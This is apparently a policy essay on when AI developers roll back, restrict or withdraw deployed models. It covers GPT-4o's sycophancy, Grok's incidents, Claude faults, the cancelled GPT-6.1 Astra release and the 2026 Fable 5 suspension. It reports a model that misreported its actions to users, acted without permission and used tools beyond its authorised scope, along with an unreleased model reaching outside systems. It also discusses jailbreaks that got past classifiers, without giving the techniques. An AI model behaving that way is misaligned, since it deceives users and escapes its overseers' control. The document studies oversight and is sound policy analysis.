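OpenAI expanded its GPT-4o update from first release to all users in about a day, which left little time to learn from the early users. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have changed the decision, because the small group of users in the A/B test had already liked the model. Some later releases have been more gradual. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow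 "in the coming days". A delay of a few days is enough to find common faults.

Several things can make the return to an old version incomplete:

- **Prompts.** Changing the system prompt is quick, but it may not remove what training has put into the weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, made this point about the sycophantic GPT-4o. The reverse also happens. Anthropic found that the instruction to write briefly, which it added to its coding assistant in April 2026, affected three models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Returning from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 would have left the fault in place.
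- **Memory.** ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations. If the faulty version has praised a user's delusion for an hour, the restored version may read that praise as background. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.
- **Tools.** Engineers may have changed a tool since the old version last ran. If the refund tool now requires a reason code that the old version never learned to supply, its refunds will fail until somebody restores the old tool as well.
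- **Customers' applications.** Other companies may have rewritten their own prompts to suit the new version, or built features that only the new version can support. The longer it has been in service, the more of them a rollback will break.

A rollback also does not help people who have already acted on a bad answer. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told users that they had received the kind of reply the company later described as a safety concern. A hospital that withdraws a faulty test would normally contact the patients it had tested, and a provider that stores conversations could similarly contact users in the most serious cases.

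### Other cases

The GPT-4o update resembles several other public cases in one respect, which is that users' complaints had a large part in exposing the fault.

| Case | Fault | Time until the company acted | What it withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini, February 2024 | Historically wrong images of people | Three weeks after launch, days after complaints spread | Images of people, for about six months |
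| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts on X, including praise of Hitler | 16 hours | Text replies on X for a few days, and the code change |
| Anthropic's Claude, August and September 2025 | Worse answers caused by three server faults | About one to four weeks for the first fixes | The faulty settings and code |
| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | About two weeks to the first limit | Some image editing |
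| Anthropic's Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Worse coding | 4 days and 15 days for two of the three changes | The changes |

Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people in its images but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as German soldiers in 1943. The company paused the generation of images of people and left the rest of the product running. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, promised extensive testing before the feature came back but did not give a score it had to reach. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore it within weeks. It returned in late August, at first only for some paying customers.

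xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts to a code change outside the language model. The change had brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok echoed extremist users. Two months earlier, after a different unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, xAI had promised a team that would monitor its answers around the clock. The July fault still lasted 16 hours, although anyone on X could read the posts.

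In January 2026 many people were using Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the product did not enforce the ban. On 9 January the company limited image generation to paying subscribers on X, but not in the separate Grok app. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Within a week X announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It is hard to tell how much the company would have done if governments had not been imposing limits of their own.

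Anthropic's two cases took longer because the faults were less visible. The first of the 2025 faults began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two more faults began on 25 August, one of which inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also restricted which conversations engineers could examine.

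As in Wiesbrock's rail example, the overall failure rate can hide a fault like this. If the rate rises from 10% to 50% in one session out of every hundred, the overall rate rises only to 10.4%. The routing error tended to send the same user back to the same wrong servers, so some customers got much worse service while most saw no change. A provider can look for such faults by recording which server, software version and prompt produced each answer, and checking the failure rate of each group separately.

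After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and more testing on its live systems, but the spring 2026 episode in Claude Code followed a similar course. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the three changes each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. One of them, the instruction to write briefly, limited text between tool calls to 25 words, according to LeadDev. Better server checks could not have prevented these faults, because they were in the product and not in the servers, as in 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has again promised stricter quality controls.

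Companies have acted fastest where few people depended on the product. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that Google withdrew an AI feature in Google Earth after a day and Meta withdrew a photo tool on Instagram after a week. This fits what O'Brien and colleagues argue about Tay and Galactica, which they say were easy to withdraw because hardly anyone relied on them.

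Leaving aside the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each decided how to respond in these cases after complaints had begun. None has attributed its response to a limit it had published beforehand. They restored an earlier version or setting, or switched off one function, rather than taking a whole model out of service.

The public record probably makes preset limits look less useful than they are. If an internal trigger stops a bad version in the first hour of a 1% release, few users notice and the press is unlikely to report it. Most public cases are ones in which such checks were missing or failed. They are good evidence of gaps in the laboratories' checks, but they cannot show how often a preset limit has worked.

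### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with its plan to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

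*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's description of the model. It did not always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. However, it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and safety, since a model that keeps working despite obstacles may also exceed its limits.

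The decision seems to have rested at least partly on a relative limit. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so a model could fall short of GPT-6 Astra and still behave better than one that OpenAI had sold for months. Jain's word "bar" suggests an absolute limit as well, but OpenAI has not published a number for either limit.

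Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout, but not how the company reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argues that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warns that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and finds it odd that anyone would debate holding it back. He adds that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without knowing that likelihood, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's limit was strict or loose.

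### Would OpenAI have withdrawn the same model from service?

Suppose OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October and made the same findings in January. The probability of a breach and the harm from it might be the same, but acting would cause more disruption. In September, users kept the model they had. By January, companies would have built applications around the new one, and some would have come to rely on its persistence. With the formula F/(F + M), if M is 20 and F rises from 1 to 5, the threshold for acting rises from about 5% to 20%.

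The burden of proof would probably change too. Before a release, staff have to show that a model is good enough, and doubt is a reason to wait, but once the model is in service, somebody has to show that it is bad enough to remove. In September, two poor evaluation results were enough reason to wait. In January, a manager could point to three months of satisfied customers, much as OpenAI's staff pointed to a favourable A/B test in April 2025.

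OpenAI would also have milder responses to try first. GPT-6 Astra already runs with safeguards that can interrupt tasks they flag as unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex the user may have to review the action, while in the API the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company could make these checks stricter or remove some of the model's tools. These restrictions would suit a model that takes unauthorised actions, but they would do less about one that reports its work inaccurately, because a user who reads a false account has no particular reason to question it.

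OpenAI still seems likely to have rolled back to GPT-6 Astra if it had found the problem within days of release. The earlier model would have been running recently and did better on the two points at issue, and OpenAI did roll back GPT-4o in those circumstances. If it had found the problem after several months, a restriction seems more likely. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o without restoring an earlier version, and its statements about GPT-6.1 Astra do not specify a score that would trigger such a withdrawal.

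OpenAI has written a more definite rule for models still in development. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a policy that OpenAI published on 18 November. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the network. Staff can also halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is a true trigger, and it is easier to adopt than a trigger for a product because stopping a research run doesn't interrupt service to customers. To stop a deployed model as quickly, OpenAI would need a fallback ready to take its traffic. Even with an earlier version available, OpenAI took a day to roll back ChatGPT in April 2025.

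## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 show?

Anthropic disabled its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for every user on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. The company did this to comply with a US government order, though it did not think the model was faulty. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

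Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

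### From release to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department restricts foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | The department allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

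The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem, and the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review it. The NSA replied that it believed people could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

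Officials then urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports the officials' account that chief executive Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The Commerce Department's letter arrived shortly afterwards, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday.

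The letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users.

### How serious was the bypass?

The administration maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also complains that Anthropic did not take the request for a fix seriously enough, given the expectations set before the release. Anthropic had itself warned in April that an earlier Mythos model was too risky to distribute widely. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as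 a munition should expect a government to believe it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic replied that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In later, fuller tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

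These results come from the company that had the most to lose, and on 26 June CNAS still called the severity contested. The two sides may also have been assessing different things. The NSA judged whether people could remove the safeguards, while Anthropic compared what the model had produced in the reported cases. If the same technique had also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, a comparison on easy flaws would have understated the danger. Anthropic says, however, that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

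Anthropic also objected to the standard it thought the government had applied. It argued that a rule of recalling any model with a narrow bypass "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Good evidence supports this argument. CNAS reports that in April the UK's AISI took less than six hours of testing to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of request. GPT-5.5 was still on public sale in June. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A trigger that fires whenever a bypass is found would therefore fire for every model, and could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

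However, the government never said that any bypass was enough to justify a suspension. It may have reasoned that a hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same hole in a weaker model's. That rule would be defensible, but it would have to specify how capable the model must be and how large the hole must be.

### The case for acting first

Under the decision rule for false triggers, the government could justify suspension without being sure that the technique gave attackers real access to Mythos-level abilities. If officials put the chance at 10%, for example, suspension had the lower expected harm as long as leaving an unsafe model in service would do more than nine times as much harm as suspending a sound one. Customers can recover from a few weeks without a model much more easily than a country can recover from a successful attack on its banks or power grid.

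Waiting for Anthropic's assessment also had a drawback, because the people who knew the safeguards best worked for Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially to go public. The tests before release also gave some reason for concern. CNAS, citing Fable 5's model card, reports that AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. If the model had to be withdrawn, it was better to do it early, since few customers can have come to depend on it in three days.

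These are good reasons to respond quickly, but not to respond in this way. As written, the order let any American who knew the technique keep using Fable 5, but barred a British hospital that had no knowledge of it. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to trusted partners. Taking Mythos 5 away from people who defend networks does little to stop strangers from getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The government may have understood the facts differently, since the official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a jailbreak of Mythos.

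Restricting the model might have been enough for the first few days. Anthropic could have sent every security-related request to Opus 4.8 while its staff and the NSA ran the same tasks on other models. The restriction might have failed, because the technique worked by getting past the safeguards that would have had to sort the requests. But comparing the reported outputs with those of public models probably takes days rather than weeks, and the result would have helped both sides decide whether to go further.

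### The order as a trigger

| Part of a trigger | Position on 12 June |
|---|---|
| Threshold | None published |
| Evidence | Amazon's report and the NSA's review, with no published standard of proof |
| Response | No access for foreign nationals without government approval |
| Person responsible | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| Deadline | Immediate |
| Return condition | None published |

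Without a threshold, outsiders found it hard to tell why the government had acted. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who could not tell whether the suspension order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national security caution. People could have checked the facts against a published limit, though it would not have removed the suspicion of an attack.

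S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required. The government and Anthropic disagree about how easily officials could reach the company's executives in the hours before the order. A prior agreement naming a contact on each side, with authority to restrict the model, would have avoided that dispute.

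The conditions for lifting the suspension stayed vague throughout. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their concerns. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" but did not mention any change to the restrictions on Fable 5. When the controls ended, he wrote that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Customers could not have estimated from these statements how long the outage would last.

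The order only restricted who could use the model, but it led to a withdrawal because Anthropic could not tell which users it was still allowed to serve. The retailer would have the same problem if it had to limit its refund assistant to customers over 18 but kept no record of their ages. Anyone who writes a restriction into a plan should therefore test in advance that the organisation can carry it out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

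### What the outage cost

Public sources describe several kinds of loss but give no total. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, though many had probably not used it by the third day. All of Anthropic's other models stayed in service, so most customers could return to the model they had used the week before. The loss was quite different from that of GPT-4o, which people had grown used to before it was removed.

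Anthropic had no equivalent model to offer the partners who used Mythos 5 for defensive work. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that by late June the government had cleared more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones, when the controls ended. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had no firm date for its return.

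The suspension also harmed other companies. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only as a preview for government-approved partners. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that investors would doubt whether American AI companies were safe investments. Such effects are hard to quantify, but an estimate of the harm from a false trigger should include them as well as the effects on Fable 5's users.

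### The price of return

To get Fable 5 back into service, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a figure for the increase.

Suppose a million harmless coding requests arrive each day along with 100 that use the technique, and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would divert about 5,000 more harmless requests a day to block 99 of the 100 bad ones. That may still be worthwhile, because each false alarm does little harm when Anthropic notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. But if the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, the 99 blocked requests were not very dangerous, and the company has made its product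 somewhat worse mainly to satisfy the government.

The 99% block rate is also less protective than it sounds. If one attempt in 100 gets through and attempts are independent, someone who tries 69 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. However, repeated attempts give Anthropic's monitoring more to detect, and the company says an answer that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to the reported technique, so it is weak evidence about variants. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

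From the start, Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A bypass can therefore get past the outer limit without reaching the behaviour that would do serious harm, and Anthropic says the Amazon technique did only that. The drawback for users is more refused requests. The Resilient Cyber essay gives a first-hand example, in which the classifier passed a request for recent literature on jailbreaks to Opus 4.8.

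Treating every intrusion into the margin as a breach would reward developers for blocking fewer requests. A developer that blocked only the most dangerous requests would probably have fewer reported jailbreaks than one that also blocked doubtful requests, because there would be less to bypass. Ortega's incident regime has a similar weakness, since it rewards developers for making few claims. A limit has to depend on what the bypass makes possible, which Anthropic tried to measure next.

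### A scale for jailbreaks

After the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
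|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output that speeds up experts in attacking systems | Output that existing tools already provide |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | One simple prompt is enough | The user needs skill and many attempts |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

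If the capability gain is zero, the assessors assign CJS-0 and stop. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may not lower this level, but they may raise it, for example if no repair is possible soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

That asymmetry is a sensible protection against commercial pressure because nobody can argue a high result down after the calculation, though people can still argue about the scores that go into it. The choice between zero and one on capability gain matters most, because a zero ends the assessment however easy and widely known the technique is. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report was that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did. On that account, the capability gain looks like zero and the result would be CJS-0. Officials who accepted the NSA's view would have given it a higher score. The scale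 would have narrowed the dispute in June to a claim that both sides could test on other models, but it would not have settled it.

### When the comparison moves

Assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same result today would represent no gain, and the jailbreak would count as CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

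Similarly, Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but it considers searches for the rest low-risk. This operating limit therefore shifts whenever a competitor releases a model that can find more vulnerabilities, so someone has to keep measuring it.

A single provider deciding whether to withdraw one model is right to compare it with other tools, because withdrawal prevents only the harm that attackers could not do by other means. If GPT-5.5 can produce the same exploit, withdrawing Fable 5 for all users prevents very little harm.

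The same reasoning can fail when applied across the whole industry. If every developer compares its new model with its competitors' latest, each gain may look small while the total ability of attackers keeps growing. The refund assistant had this problem when each version was allowed to fail 5% more often than the one before. The least careful developer also sets the baseline for the others if a model whose safeguards can be broken cheaply counts as an available tool. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July the safety organisation FAR.AI could reliably break the safeguards of two of four leading models for under $300 each, though Fable 5's held. A fixed limit on what any public model may help an attacker do, used alongside the relative one, would reduce both problems.

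### What each level sets off

The draft commits Anthropic to a response only at the most severe level, which includes, for example, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. In that case, Anthropic will begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The draft sets no deadline for that confirmation and does not require Anthropic to suspend the model at any level.

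A few days earlier, CNAS had proposed four criteria for rating a jailbreak: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long agent tasks, how dangerous the output is, and how many people can reproduce it. CNAS also listed responses, from repairing the fault to ending public access, but didn't tie them to particular scores. Assigning those responses to Anthropic's levels would produce something close to a usable set of triggers. The deadlines given here are invented.

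| Level | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 | Repair the specific fault | 30 days |
| CJS-2 | Correct the safeguards more broadly | One week |
| CJS-3 | Limit access to users with a verified identity | 24 hours |
| CJS-4 | Suspend public access | One hour after confirmation |

Only a provider that can already verify identities can use the CJS-3 response. Any other provider would have to either leave a serious jailbreak open or suspend the model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

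### Criticism since July

The sharpest criticism comes from a Resilient Cyber essay. Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The essay points out that CVSS ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on it. The essay argues that Anthropic's draft has the same gap, because jailbreaks of a customer service chatbot and of an agent that controls live infrastructure can get the same score, though the second could do far more damage. Organisations that deploy a model would have to add their own context, and the author expects that most won't, because most didn't with CVSS.

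He also objects to developers owning the scale used to judge their products, and would prefer to merge it with an existing effort such as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security body OWASP. He is a founding member of that project. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, he says that laboratories listen to people who report problems but dispute the severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

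In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, took a step towards a common standard by proposing a system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. A shared scale would let companies compare findings, but the objection about ownership also applies to the Forum. The White House announced its own framework for evaluating advanced models in the summer but chose not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). The public therefore cannot check whether the government and the developers would give the next jailbreak the same rating.

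## What have developers and laws committed to, and who decides?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains probably the most explicit public commitment to withdraw a model whose risks have become unacceptable. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

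### The European code

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, and not the applications that other companies build on them.

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to set measurable tiers for each main systemic risk. The tiers are based on what the model can do and may also take account of how it tends to behave. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do now. The signatory must leave a safety margin because tests may underestimate the model's abilities, those abilities may improve after the assessment, and people may get around the model's safeguards.

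Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, sell or use the model only while it judges the risks acceptable. If it finds that the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory's report to the Commission's AI Office must justify the decision to proceed and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

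Those conditions resemble triggers, but the code links them to withdrawal only indirectly. Suppose a provider argues that its model is safe to sell because its filters stop 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. It lists a jailbreak that cuts this to 90% as a condition that would undermine the argument, and a few months later someone publishes such a jailbreak. The provider must then reassess the risk and update its report. It has to restrict or withdraw the model only if it concludes that the risk is now unacceptable, and the code does not set a specific deadline for deciding.

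A provider could close this gap by specifying a response, a deadline and a responsible person for each condition. Some may already have done so in their full reports, which go to the AI Office and not to the public.

### Recall and correction under the AI Act

The AI Act's definitions of "recall" and "withdrawal" suit physical goods better than hosted models. Under the Act, a provider that switches off a model its customers already use is recalling it, not withdrawing it. An organisation that uses these terms in a contract or an incident plan should therefore define them.

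The Act most clearly requires action on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. A provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. An organisation that uses the system must suspend it if it has reason to believe normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The retailer's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so neither duty would apply.

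For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require its provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers there. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no measured level of risk at which the Commission must use these powers.

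| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to correct high-risk systems | Originally 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

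artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that the powers available from August 2026 include recalls. The Commission therefore gained its power about seven weeks after the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5.

### Four company frameworks

OpenAI works under two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own older policy, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The equivalents at the other two companies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1.

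| Framework | Once a model is in service | Who decides | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework | Monitor use, contain incidents "if necessary", and consider every six months whether to update the model's report | As in the row below, with the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary overseeing risk in the EU | "Holistic judgment" of whether a model has reached a threshold |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Reassess the model if the way it is deployed changes significantly | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee | Leaders can reject the advice, and can adjust requirements if a rival acts first |
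| Anthropic | Report on the risks of all public models every three to six months, and explain whether the benefits justify them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Pausing is mostly optional |
| Google DeepMind | Review safeguards in the light of monitoring and incidents | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Safeguards need only be proportionate to the risk |

None of the four frameworks specifies an observation that would require the company to withdraw a released model. OpenAI's governance framework comes closest. Following the European code, it commits the company to record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a release may fail, but it does not publish them. It also mentions "trigger points", such as reason to believe that a model's risks have changed, but these lead to a lighter evaluation, not to a restriction. The company's incident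 plan contains procedures for rating severity and notifying staff, but the public summary omits the severity levels and does not identify who may switch a model off.

OpenAI's two documents also define serious harm differently. The governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The preparedness framework covers disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that helped to cause 200 deaths in one incident would fall under the first but probably not the second.

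Google DeepMind's framework has an explicit safety margin. Its critical capability levels mark the point at which a model without safeguards could do severe harm, and a lower "alert threshold" warns that a model may reach that point before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which may include changing the threshold if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company move a limit after learning that a model has crossed it. Waymo's safety board had similar freedom when it chose a standard for the company's school bus incidents after they had happened.

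Anthropic's policy used to be more exact. The change log records that in 2024 the company dropped a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level, because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise figure. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which could miss new risks or be too cautious. Some breaches of the older rules could be checked objectively. Anthropic (2026) records that the company once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It admitted the lapse and lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing.

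Anthropic has also twice revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research since February 2026. The threshold is met when progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two did before. If models normally improve in a year as much as a ninefold increase in scale would allow, doubling that rate would correspond to an 81-fold increase. Even with that definition, the company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its experience is good evidence that exact limits on capabilities are hard to write and keep, but weaker evidence about limits on conduct that a provider can count, such as the number of unauthorised actions per 10,000 tasks.

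### Capability before release and conduct afterwards

One criticism of frameworks like these is that they set thresholds for what a model can do before its release but hardly any limits on what it may do afterwards, and the texts mostly support this. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it.

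Such thresholds have already affected how a developer trains and releases models. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as signs of growing risk. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead and that the company is rewriting its preparedness framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra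 was the first model to meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release. The pause and the added safeguards both came before the model's public release.

The developers' frameworks address how models behave. Google DeepMind tracks whether a model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, to undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, the company's periodic reviews may consider how it tends to behave. OpenAI's preparedness framework lists undermining safeguards, including a model's propensity to do so, as an area for research. OpenAI's governance framework counts autonomous conduct that would be extortion or theft if a human did it as a loss-of-control risk. All of these provisions feed into an assessment, and none specifies how many incidents would lead to withdrawal.

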